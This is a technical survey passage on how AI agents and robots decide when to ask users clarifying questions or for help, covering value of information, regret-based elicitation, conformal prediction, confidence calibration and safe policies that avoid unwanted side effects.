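If a question carries a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile when *p* lies between about 0.17 and 0.989. Before the penalty, the gain from asking is the smaller of 6*p* and 94(1 − *p*), which peaks at 5.64 when *p* = 0.94. If the penalty is larger than that, asking is never worthwhile. This peak equals the lowest worst-case regret we found earlier for a robot that chooses at random. The two agree because the robot loses most from not knowing when *p* = 0.94, where crossing and the detour are worth the same and neither is a better guess.

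The range is lopsided because the two mistakes differ greatly in size. A robot that would otherwise take the detour can gain at most 6 points from an answer, so it stops asking once it is about five-sixths sure that the user minds. A robot that would otherwise cross might lose 94 points, so it should keep asking until it is almost certain that dirt is fine. In general, if a needless detour wastes *g* points and a wrong crossing loses *L*, asking pays when *p* is between *c*/*g* and 1 − *c*/*L*. Increasing *L* moves the upper limit closer to 1 without changing the lower one. With the milder penalty of 20 points for a dirty carpet, *L* is 14 and the range ends at 0.93.

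A poor estimate of *p* also does the most damage near the upper limit. The robot should ask at 98% and cross at 99.5%, but few sources of probabilities are precise enough to distinguish the two.

### The general formula

Let *θ* stand for everything the agent does not know, *a* for an action, and *U*(*θ*, *a*) for how good that action is when *θ* is the truth. The expected value of perfect information is

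EVPI = E[max over *a* of *U*(*θ*, *a*)] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*θ*, *a*)]

where E is the average over the agent's beliefs about *θ*. The first term is the average result if the agent learns *θ* before it acts, and the second is the best average it can get without learning anything. For the carpet, the difference is the smaller of 6*p* and 94(1 − *p*).

Most questions reveal only part of *θ*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the version for a single question *q* with possible answers *y*:

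VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *q*) · *V*(beliefs after *y*) − *V*(beliefs now)

*V* is the average value of the best action under the given beliefs. The agent picks the question with the highest VoI(*q*) − *c* and asks it if the result is positive. VoI(*q*) cannot be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. VoI(*q*) also cannot exceed the EVPI, so if the EVPI is below *c*, the agent need not look for a question.

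This rule looks only one question ahead, so the robot can stop asking too soon. Suppose the short route crosses two rugs, and there is an independent 50% chance that the user minds dirt on each. The robot would not cross with permission to dirty only one rug, so each question is worth nothing by itself. But there is a 25% chance that both rugs are fine, which would save 6 points, so the two answers together are worth 1.5. At half a point per question, the robot should ask about the first rug and, if the user doesn't mind dirt there, about the second. Under the one-step rule, it asks about neither unless it can ask about both in one question.

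### Choosing questions without probabilities

A robot in an unfamiliar house may have no good way to estimate *p*. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose questions by minimax regret instead. Their agent knows everything about its MDP except the rewards. For each reward *r*(*s*, *a*) it has only an upper and a lower bound. If *V*ᵣ(*π*) is the value of policy *π* under reward function *r*, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

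min over *π* of max over *r* of [max over *π′* of *V*ᵣ(*π′*) − *V*ᵣ(*π*)]

The part in square brackets is the regret of *π* if *r* is the true reward function, and *r* ranges over all reward functions within the bounds. If the chosen policy's largest regret is *δ*, no other policy can beat it by more than *δ*, whatever the true rewards are. The agent can stop asking when *δ* is small enough.

Each question has the form "is *r*(*s*, *a*) at least *b*?", with *b* halfway between the bounds, so either answer halves the gap. To decide which reward to ask about, the agent multiplies each gap by how often the action is taken, counting both its current policy and the rival policy that makes the current one look worst. The agent gains nothing by asking about an action that neither policy takes.

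On 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably best policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, 67.8% of the uncertainty about the rewards remained. A simpler method, which always asked about the widest gap, left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger test, about sharing computing resources between two servers, the agent asked about 12% of the 900 possible combinations of state and action. An agent can evidently choose well without resolving most of its uncertainty.

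For the carpet robot, asking leaves a regret of *c* in both houses, while the detour's largest regret is 6. Under the minimax rule, the robot therefore asks whenever *c* is below 6 points (or 5.64, if it may also choose at random), even if the user almost certainly minds dirt. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, the robot would give up 5 points for an answer that is worth 0.06 points on average at *p* = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues' robot, which has no probabilities for what its user minds, also uses minimax regret to choose which features to ask about.

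### Asking a designer to choose between reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one, but it gets that evidence only once. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gathers evidence through a series of questions instead. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an agent that buys flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She tells the agent to minimise the price, sees it pick a 6-dollar flight with a stopover, and adds a penalty for stopovers. The agent now picks the 7-dollar nonstop flight, which is the one she wants, so she makes no more changes. Because the agent never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she has forgotten about them, and the agent buys an overnight flight the next time it shops.

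Her final reward function shows only that the 7-dollar flight is the best of the original set. To learn about overnight flights, the agent needs her opinion of flights that are not the best. It proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a large set of possible true reward functions *r*\* and a probability for each.
2. It offers Alice a short list of reward functions and asks which would lead to the best choice among the original flights. In the example, both options ignore stopovers. One leads to the 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to an 8-dollar daytime flight.
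3. Alice picks the second. For each possible *r*\*, the agent calculates how likely she was to pick it, assuming that the probability of choosing option *w* is proportional to exp(*β* · the true value of the behaviour that *w* leads to). A larger *β* means that she makes fewer mistakes.
4. The agent multiplies each *r*\*'s old probability by this likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Reward functions under which she dislikes overnight flights gain probability.
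5. It chooses a new list and asks again.

The carpet example shows how strong this kind of evidence is. Suppose that *p* is 0.94 and the designer must choose between a reward function that makes the robot cross the carpet and one that makes it take the detour. With *β* = 0.5, the value in the researchers' tests, a designer whose user does not mind dirt picks the better function about 95% of the time, because the wrong one loses only 6 points. If the user minds, the wrong one loses 94 points, and the designer almost never picks it. Choosing the function that crosses therefore raises *p* almost to 1, while choosing the one that takes the detour lowers *p* only to about 0.43, because the designer might have chosen it by mistake.

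To choose the list in step 2, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn:

expected information gain = *H*(answer) − E[*H*(answer | *r*\*)]

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is larger when the agent is less able to predict the answer. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew *r*\*, which happens when Alice herself can hardly choose between the options. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the agent starts with one reward function and keeps adding whichever raises the expected gain most. Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which the designer sets the weights of a few features, perhaps with sliders on a screen, while the others stay fixed.

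The researchers tested the method on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and on moving around a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. A simulated designer answered 20 questions, and they then measured regret in 100 new environments. Short lists, even random ones, beat ordinary inverse reward design after about five questions. Carefully chosen lists did much better than random ones and as well as the best of 10,000 random lists. But the simulated designer made mistakes at the rate the algorithm assumed, so the tests are only weak evidence of how well the method would work with real designers. In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features but the agent assumed that it did not, and the agent chose badly even though it had become very sure of its beliefs.

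### Information gain for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no list of everything its user might want, so researchers use language models to estimate the quantities in these formulas. One common measure, which *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies to problem-solving agents, is how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about the right solution:

IG(*q*, *a*) = *H*(solution | task) − *H*(solution | task, *q*, *a*)

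Here *a* is the answer, which the agent does not know yet, so it averages over the possible answers. It also does not know the true probabilities of the solutions, so it has to use the language model's probabilities instead.

Information gain differs from the value of information. An honest answer about the carpet carries one bit of information when *p* is 0.5 and about a third of a bit when *p* is 0.94, although the second answer is worth nearly twice as much. It also carries a third of a bit when *p* is 0.06, where it is worth only 0.36 points. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers may reveal a lot about the user but cannot help with this choice, while asking about an arrival deadline can settle it.

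Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid part of this problem by measuring information about the user's goal for the task. They trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent doing customer-service work. During training, the question earns a reward equal to the change in the log-probability that the model gives to the true goal *G*\*, divided by the number of tokens *n* in the goal:

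reward = (1/*n*) · [log *P*(*G*\* | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(*G*\* | conversation)]

The model earns zero reward for asking nothing and a negative reward for asking a question that makes the goal look less likely. A simulated user gives information only when the question is specific and relevant. With a more generous user, the model could earn rewards by asking vague questions.

The trained model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% on shop and airline tasks. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps in total. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. Asking more questions helped only up to a point, after which success levelled off or fell. Missing information explained only a small part of some agents' failures. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with the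 vague request and on 18.0% when it had the user's full intent from the start.

The timing in this design is a weakness for avoiding side effects. The model considers asking only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result, which is too late to prevent harm if the first tool call permanently deletes something.

### Counterfactual information gain

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score a question by comparing the real conversation with one in which the user's reply is missing. Their training method, CIGAsk, calculates

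CIG = log *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer | conversation without it)

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the language model, which does not change during training. When the researchers used the model in training to score its own questions instead, accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale where 1 is perfect. (The scale, F1, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.)

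This score applies only to questions the model asks, so the model can't learn from it when to ask. A second reward trains the model to make that decision. The model gains 0.3 for asking when a request is ambiguous and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking.

The main test used questions about financial tables and text. One question was about an "operating loss carryforward" but didn't specify 2018 or 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", received the same question again and answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure. It asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. When trained without the second reward, it did so on only 17.1% of ambiguous requests. Without CIG, it still asked often, but its answers after asking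 were less accurate.

The model asked about 26% of clear requests. Because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly three in five of the requests it asked about would have been clear. CIGAsk also needs training data in which somebody has already marked the correct answers and the ambiguous requests.

### Perfect information about tool settings

Agents often act by calling tools, which are functions with named settings called parameters. A tool for forwarding email, for example, needs a message and a recipient. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of perfect information about these parameters. A language model proposes several complete or partial tool calls. Each parameter that the user has specified gets a probability of 1. An unspecified parameter gets 1/*k* if it has *k* possible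 values, or a very small probability if its possible values are unlimited. The score *π* of each proposed call is the product of these probabilities.

A question sorts the proposed calls into groups, one for each possible answer. Its value is

EVPI(*q*) = Σ over groups of (highest *π* in the group) − highest *π* overall

In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there were two. Each of the two possible calls scores 1/2, and asking which email the user means puts them in separate groups. The question is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, the increase in the chance of making the right call.

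The agent subtracts from this a penalty that grows each time it repeats a question about the same parameter. The first question about each parameter carries no penalty, so the formula penalises repetition rather than interruption itself. The agent stops asking when the best question is worth less than a tenth of the highest *π*.

Suri and colleagues tested the agent with simulated users on tasks such as editing documents, trading shares and booking travel. Running on the older model GPT-4o, the agent made 59.7% of the required calls correctly on ambiguous requests and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best competing method reached 55.7% with 2.56 questions. The agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request contained everything needed. The researchers also used *π* to adjust training rewards, giving a small model larger rewards for asking when it was uncertain and for acting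 when it was sure. This raised its accuracy on a test of when to ask from 36.5% to 65.2%.

In this method, every wrong decision is equally bad, so deleting the wrong folder counts the same as giving a file the wrong name. If a robot is 98% sure that dirt is fine, the carpet question is worth 0.02 in this version of the formula, well below the stopping threshold of 0.098, so the robot crosses without asking. With the real payoffs, the same question is worth 1.88 points and the robot should ask.

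### Including the stakes

Dong and colleagues' method accounts for how much a mistake would matter. It prompts a language model to estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, then to simulate the answers to each question the agent could ask. In one test, the agent earned 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, with the same penalty per question. Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best carefully tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

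An agent following this rule did worse when the penalty for each question was high. On the animal and medical tasks with one model, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less reliable for medical diagnosis, where the stakes were highest.

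Sometimes it is better to act and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by adding the expected benefit of a later correction to the value of acting now. When simulated users could correct its answers, the paper's agent asked fewer questions, while an agent that used information gain asked more. If the carpet robot could clean up after a complaint, so that a wrong crossing lost 8 points instead of 94, it should stop asking at *p* = 0.875. If the stain is permanent, a complaint can't reduce the loss. On simulated kitchen tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

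These calculations assume that the agent will make the best use of the answer. Huang and colleagues drop that assumption and measure the value of asking directly. During training, they run the same agent from the same point in a conversation, with and without an added question, and compare how well it does the task. The difference can be negative even when there is no penalty for asking, because the agent may misuse the answer. A small controller is trained to predict this difference, and the agent asks only when the prediction is positive. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method beat the strongest alternative by 13.2 percentage points on a travel-planning test.

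### When the model leaves out the carpet

The box-pushing robot has no entry for dirt in its model, so it plans as if *p* were 1 and would decide not to ask under any calculation of this kind. The value of the carpet question is the smaller of 6*p* and 94(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* = 1, so asking is worth −*c*. The size of the harm makes no difference, because the formula multiplies it by zero. Reducing *c* doesn't help either, since the robot would expect to gain nothing from asking even if *c* were 0.

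The same gap exists in the methods for learned rewards and language models. Mindermann and colleagues note that their agent cannot infer a weight for a feature that is missing from the training environment. Suri and colleagues' agent asks about the parameters of its tools, so it has no reason to ask about damage that no parameter describes. Huang and colleagues' controller chooses from a fixed list of things to ask about. A language model that writes its own list of what the user might want can cover much more, but if no item mentions the carpet, it still calculates the value of asking about it as −*c*. Each of these agents needs some sign that its model is incomplete before it can work out that the question is worth asking.

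## Noticing that the model is missing something

The model may be incomplete when, for example, the situation is unusual or people have often corrected the agent before.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar et al., 2018) describes a self-driving car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. When it meets an ambulance on a real road, it keeps driving instead of pulling over. Ambulances are an unknown unknown for the car, unlike dirt for the carpet robot, and more practice in the same simulator would not change that. An agent could spread its probabilities over many possible models of the world, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that this requires one of those models to be at least roughly right.

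### Distance from past situations

Researchers call a situation "out of distribution" if it is unlike those an agent has learned from. To detect one, the agent can describe each situation as a list of numbers *x* and keep a record of the situations in which a mentor has shown it what to do. In a new situation, it calculates the distance to the nearest recorded one, *x′*, and asks if the distance is above a threshold. This works if similar situations call for similar actions, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

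|*μ*(*x*, *π*ᵐ(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π*ᵐ(*x′*))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖

Here *μ* is the payoff, *π*ᵐ(*x*) is the mentor's action in *x*, and *L* is a constant. An agent in *x* that copies what the mentor did in *x′* then loses at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*. The researchers use this assumption to prove guarantees for agents whose mistakes are irreversible.

A distance signal raises false alarms when a situation is new in some harmless way, such as a box of an unusual weight. It also misses any difference that the agent does not record. Suppose the box-pushing robot records only the box's position in metres and its weight in kilograms:

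| Day | Recorded position and weight | Clean rug (not recorded) | Result of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | (2, 3, 5) | No | No harm |
| Today | (2, 3, 5) | Yes | Dirty rug |

The distance between the two days is 0, so the robot does not ask for help, no matter how low its threshold is. Local generalization also fails. If today's mentor would carry the box, for a payoff of 1, and pushing it has a payoff of 0, then the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is *L* × 0, which is 0. A longer record of past pushes would not help.

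The robot might still get a warning if it also records something that changes when a rug is present, such as the load on its motors. Suppose the load rises from 10 to 14 when the box drags on a rug. The distance is now 4, so a robot with a threshold of 2 asks what to do, even though it has no concept of a rug.

### Disagreement among several models

Another method is to train several models and have the agent ask for help when they recommend different actions. This can reveal a gap that only some of the models have. But if all of them were trained in rooms without rugs, they will all recommend pushing the box, so the agent won't ask for help.

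Shared errors are common. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding models, all since superseded, predict whether they would succeed at each of 100 software tasks. The three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. An agent that asked for help only when the models disagreed would therefore have missed about 76 wrong predictions. When told to look for bugs in finished work before predicting, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

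### "Knows what it knows" learning

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard, known as KWIK. For every input, the learner must either give an answer within *ε* of the truth or say "I don't know", written ⊥. One wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most *δ*. The number of ⊥ replies must also stay below a fixed bound *B*(*ε*, *δ*). After each ⊥, the learner observes the right answer, possibly with noise. The inputs can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. This suits agents, whose own actions affect which inputs they see next.

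The simplest KWIK method keeps a list of hypotheses and outputs ⊥ whenever their predictions differ. In the paper's example, a bar has *n* regular customers. One starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. With 10 customers, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. If all the remaining pairs give the same prediction for tonight's crowd, the learner makes that prediction. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, observes what happens and crosses off every pair that gave the wrong prediction. Each ⊥ removes at least one pair, so the learner outputs it at most 89 times. Learning the outcome for each possible crowd separately could take 1,024 ⊥ outputs.

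Another example shows how a best guess can hide a gap in what an agent knows. An agent wants the cheapest of three routes, and the cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features. The agent does not know the weights. On the middle route it learns that a stretch with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A stretch with [0, 1, 1] must therefore cost 2, but the data do not determine the cost of one with [0, 0, 1]. An agent that just fits weights to the data might choose the weights [1, 1, 1], estimate 14 for the top route and 13 for the middle one, and take the middle route forever, even though the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner recognises that it does not know the cost of [0, 0, 1], so it can try the top route and find out.

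A learner that never guesses may have to say "I don't know" (⊥) many times. Suppose an outcome occurs only when every condition on some unknown list holds, and the list is drawn from *n* yes-or-no conditions. A learner that may guess makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to say ⊥ on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times. For 20 conditions, that is at most 21 mistakes compared with roughly a thousand ⊥ replies. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make some mistakes in exchange for fewer ⊥ replies.

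The learner is guaranteed to answer correctly only if the truth is among its hypotheses. If every hypothesis of the box-pushing robot ignores dirt, they all agree that pushing is fine, and the robot never says ⊥. An answer that contradicts all the remaining hypotheses would prove that the list is incomplete, but the learner sees answers only after saying ⊥. If its hypotheses always agree, it can therefore find out that something is missing only if somebody objects without being asked.

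### Learned maps of blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn such objections into a map of where an agent should ask. They call a state, as the agent perceives it, a blind spot if the agent's usual action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. For the self-driving car, a stretch of road is a blind spot if an ambulance might be there. The method works as follows:

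1. The agent learns a policy in a simulator.
2. In the real setting, a person either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and stops it when it does something unacceptable. This labels each state the person or agent visits as acceptable or unacceptable.
3. An algorithm combines conflicting labels. One correction is enough to make a state a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves it safe, because the ambulance may simply not have come yet. Demonstrations are harder to interpret, since a person who acts differently from the agent may just have picked another good action.
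4. A classifier uses these results to estimate the probability that each state is a blind spot, including states nobody has labelled.
5. The agent asks for help when that probability is above a threshold.

The researchers tested this on a version of the game FlappyBird, in which an agent steers a bird between pipes. Flying high near some copper pipes is dangerous, but the agent cannot tell copper from steel. A simulated overseer objected only to serious mistakes.

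| When the agent asks | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Using a map from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Using a map from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked better because they come from states the agent itself reaches. A good demonstrator stays away from danger, so demonstrations contain few labels from dangerous states. When the overseer also reviewed the demonstrations and approved harmless differences, the agent asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. It had learned that the starting states were safe, and then flew high into areas the demonstrations had never covered.

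Even with the best map, the agent performed far worse than one that always asks. The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent records. A car with no category for ambulances may still record a vehicle's size or colour, just as the robot recorded the load on its motors. If a rug changes nothing the robot records, the map can only mark that part of the floor permanently, and the robot will ask there whether or not a rug is present. But the robot doesn't need to understand the harm. As Saisubramanian and colleagues note, an agent that gets feedback may only need to observe the conditions that lead to a side effect, while one that must identify side effects on its own needs much more general knowledge.

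### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers, using a record of how the model scored the right answer in the past. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, has these steps:

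1. A language model proposes four possible actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option *y* a probability *f*(*x*)ᵧ, where *x* describes the situation.
3. Beforehand, people label the right option in *N* example situations. The score of each example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
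4. The threshold *q̂* is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and *ε* is the error rate that the user will accept.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q̂*.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For example, suppose there are nine labelled situations and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. Then *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the eighth smallest score is 0.7, and the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. With the plastic bowl at 0.55 and the metal bowl at 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks. At 0.8 and 0.15, it would use the plastic bowl without asking. (These numbers are invented.)

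The coverage guarantee is that the set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − *ε*. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the right option is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the threshold then becomes more lenient, the sets grow and the robot asks more often.

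For tasks with several steps, KnowNo gives each example task one score, based on the step where the right option had its lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan. In a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method without calibration succeeded in 72% of trials and asked at 72% of steps. In a kitchen test like the one with the bowls, KnowNo asked in 67% of trials and chose a correct plan in 87%, with a target of 85%. The researchers used 400 labelled examples. Labelling took one and a half hours for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

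Ren and colleagues also tried running the language model 20 times with different prompts and counting how often it chose each option. In some situations it never chose the right option, so that option got a probability of zero and could not enter the set.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over situations, so a robot can satisfy it and still fail every time in one rare kind. Suppose there is a rug in the box-pushing robot's way on one push in ten. The robot cannot detect rugs, so it always gives pushing a probability of 98% and carrying the box 2%. With a target of 85%, its set contains only pushing, so it never asks, dirties every rug, and is right 90% of the time. If the user raises the target to 95%, the threshold drops to 2%, both options are in every set, and the robot asks before every push. The calibration examples show how often the robot goes wrong, but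 the robot cannot tell which pushes involve a rug, so it can only ask always or never.

The person must also answer correctly, and the text given to the language model must describe everything relevant in the room. Ren and colleagues call this second requirement, together with the assumption that the robot can carry out its plans, their main limitation. The "option not listed" entry helps when the right action is missing from the list, but only if the model gives that entry enough probability.

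The guarantee also requires new situations to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested this with agents that follow spoken-style directions through photographed buildings. Calibrating on single steps, as if they were independent, missed the target in most tests. With a target of 90%, one agent's sets of possible moves included the right one at only 85% of steps. Like KnowNo, their method gives each route one score, from its worst step. When the test routes came from the same pool as the calibration routes, the share of routes with the right move in every set matched the target almost exactly on average. In new buildings, only one of six combinations of agent and dataset reached that target, although the average share of steps with the right move in the set stayed above it. The sets were also large, averaging 6.7 moves instead of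 2.6 for one agent.

In a simulation where a perfect helper supplied the right move, that agent reached its destination 71.2% of the time without help. Its success rate was 76.9% when it asked for help 6.4% of the time, 91.1% when it asked 32.3% of the time, and 98.8% when it asked 68.7% of the time.

Training can make a model ask for help less often. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) penalised a small language model during training whenever its set of possible actions contained both the right action and a wrong one. Before training, the set always contained all six possible actions, so the model asked at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and training with the new penalty reduced it to 9.7%. Both versions covered 98.7% of missions. On 80 missions with different objects in a smaller space, without being calibrated again, the model trained with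 the penalty asked at 6% of steps and covered 98.1% of missions. The guarantee did not apply to these missions, so the result is encouraging but is little evidence of how the model would handle a larger change, such as a new building.

### Do language models know when they will fail?

The language-model agents tested so far are usually far too confident that they will succeed, so an agent that asks for help only when its estimated chance of success is low may not ask when it needs to. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its finished work and predicted 73% success on average, but succeeded at 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and succeeded at 22%.

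A correction or a calibrated threshold would fix a model that was always too confident by the same amount, so it matters more whether the model is less confident when it fails than when it succeeds. The usual measure is the probability that a random success has a higher confidence score than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reviews of finished work scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Predictions made before starting seemed slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the differences could be chance. Two of the models usually became less confident as they worked, but by almost the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail. An agent that asked for help when its confidence dropped would therefore have asked about both sound and faulty work.

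A single confidence number also mixes doubt about the action with doubt about what the user wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had agents report the two separately and ask when doubt about the request was high, which helped most of the five models tested recognise vague requests. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions still exceeded its success rate in every test. On household tasks, failed attempts tend to run long, so counting the steps predicted failure even better than combined confidence scores, which seemed to predict it very well. The step count is little help in deciding whether to ask before the first step.

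Training on actual outcomes works better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state its confidence *c* at each step, with a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average, this reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent could partly predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, early enough to ask for help before doing damage. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

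All of these scores measure success at the task, and most side effects don't stop the agent from completing it. A box-pushing robot with perfectly accurate confidence scores could be 99% sure of delivering the box, deliver it, and still dirty the rug every time. Its confidence would be lower because of the rug only if somebody had counted a dirty rug as a failure in the training data.

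## Choosing which changes to ask about

A robot that knows its model is incomplete may have more questions than its user is willing to answer. The full map in the 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues has a carpet, three boxes and three doors, and the robot does not know which of these seven features it may change. Three of the seven answers could never affect what it does. The 2018 method finds the features that could matter and picks a few of them to ask about in a single question. A second method, from 2020, is for a robot that cannot reach its goal without permission to change something.

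### The best policy without asking

The robot treats unknown features as locked until it learns otherwise, although the user already considers each one either free or locked. Both methods assume that the robot's information may be incomplete but is correct, so the user doesn't mind changes to the features the robot counts as free. Zhang and colleagues call the best policy that changes only free features "safely-optimal."

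The robot finds this policy with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum when the constraints are weighted sums too. The program chooses a number *x*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action, which is how often the robot can expect to take action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted by *γ*. It maximises the total expected reward,

Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*, *a*)

subject to two constraints:

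- **Flow:** for every state *s′*, Σ over *a′* of *x*(*s′*, *a′*) = *γ* Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), plus 1 if *s′* is the starting state.
- **Safety:** *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every state *s* in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

The flow constraint limits how often the robot can act in a state to how often it arrives there, counting the start as one arrival. Without it, the program could assign endless visits to whichever action has the highest reward. The safety constraint rules out every state with a forbidden change. Together, the two constraints also rule out actions that lead to such states. For example, if the robot crossed the carpet, the flow constraint would require visits to a state with a dirty carpet, but the safety constraint sets those visits to zero. To turn the solution into a policy, the robot chooses each action in a state with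 probability proportional to its *x*(*s*, *a*).

These constraints are strict. The robot cannot open a door that it must leave unchanged, even if it closes the door afterwards, because the door is open in the meantime. It also cannot take an action with a one-in-a-million chance of dirtying a carpet that it must keep clean, because even that chance raises the expected number of visits to a forbidden state above zero. Large problems can take too long to solve exactly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that approximate methods may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality or both.

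### Which answers could change the policy

On the map, the robot starts in the bottom left corner. Door d1 is open, and doors d2 and d3 are closed. Four routes to the switch matter, listed here from best to worst:

| Route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Go through d1, move box b1, open d2 | b1, d2 |
| Go through d1, move box b2, open d2 | b2, d2 |
| Go through d1, walk round all the boxes, open d2 | d2 |

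Each route is best for some combination of answers. For example, if the carpet is free, the robot should cross it, and if only the carpet is locked, the robot should move b1 and open d2. A policy is dominating if it is safely optimal for at least one combination of answers. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it, so the relevant features here are the carpet, b1, b2 and d2.

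The robot never needs to ask about box b3 or door d3. The best policy leaves them alone whatever the user says about the other features, so neither permission to change them nor a refusal would affect how well the robot does. The same is true of d1, which is already open. The value of information about these three features is therefore zero for any probabilities, and the robot can rule out asking about them without guessing what its user wants.

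The obvious way to find the dominating policies is to solve the linear program for every possible set of locked features, which here means 2⁷ = 128 times. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DomPolicies, does much less work:

1. It solves the problem with no unknown feature locked, and lists the features that the resulting policy changes.
2. It locks combinations of the listed features, smallest first, and solves the problem again for each. Whenever a new policy changes a feature that is not on the list, it adds that feature.
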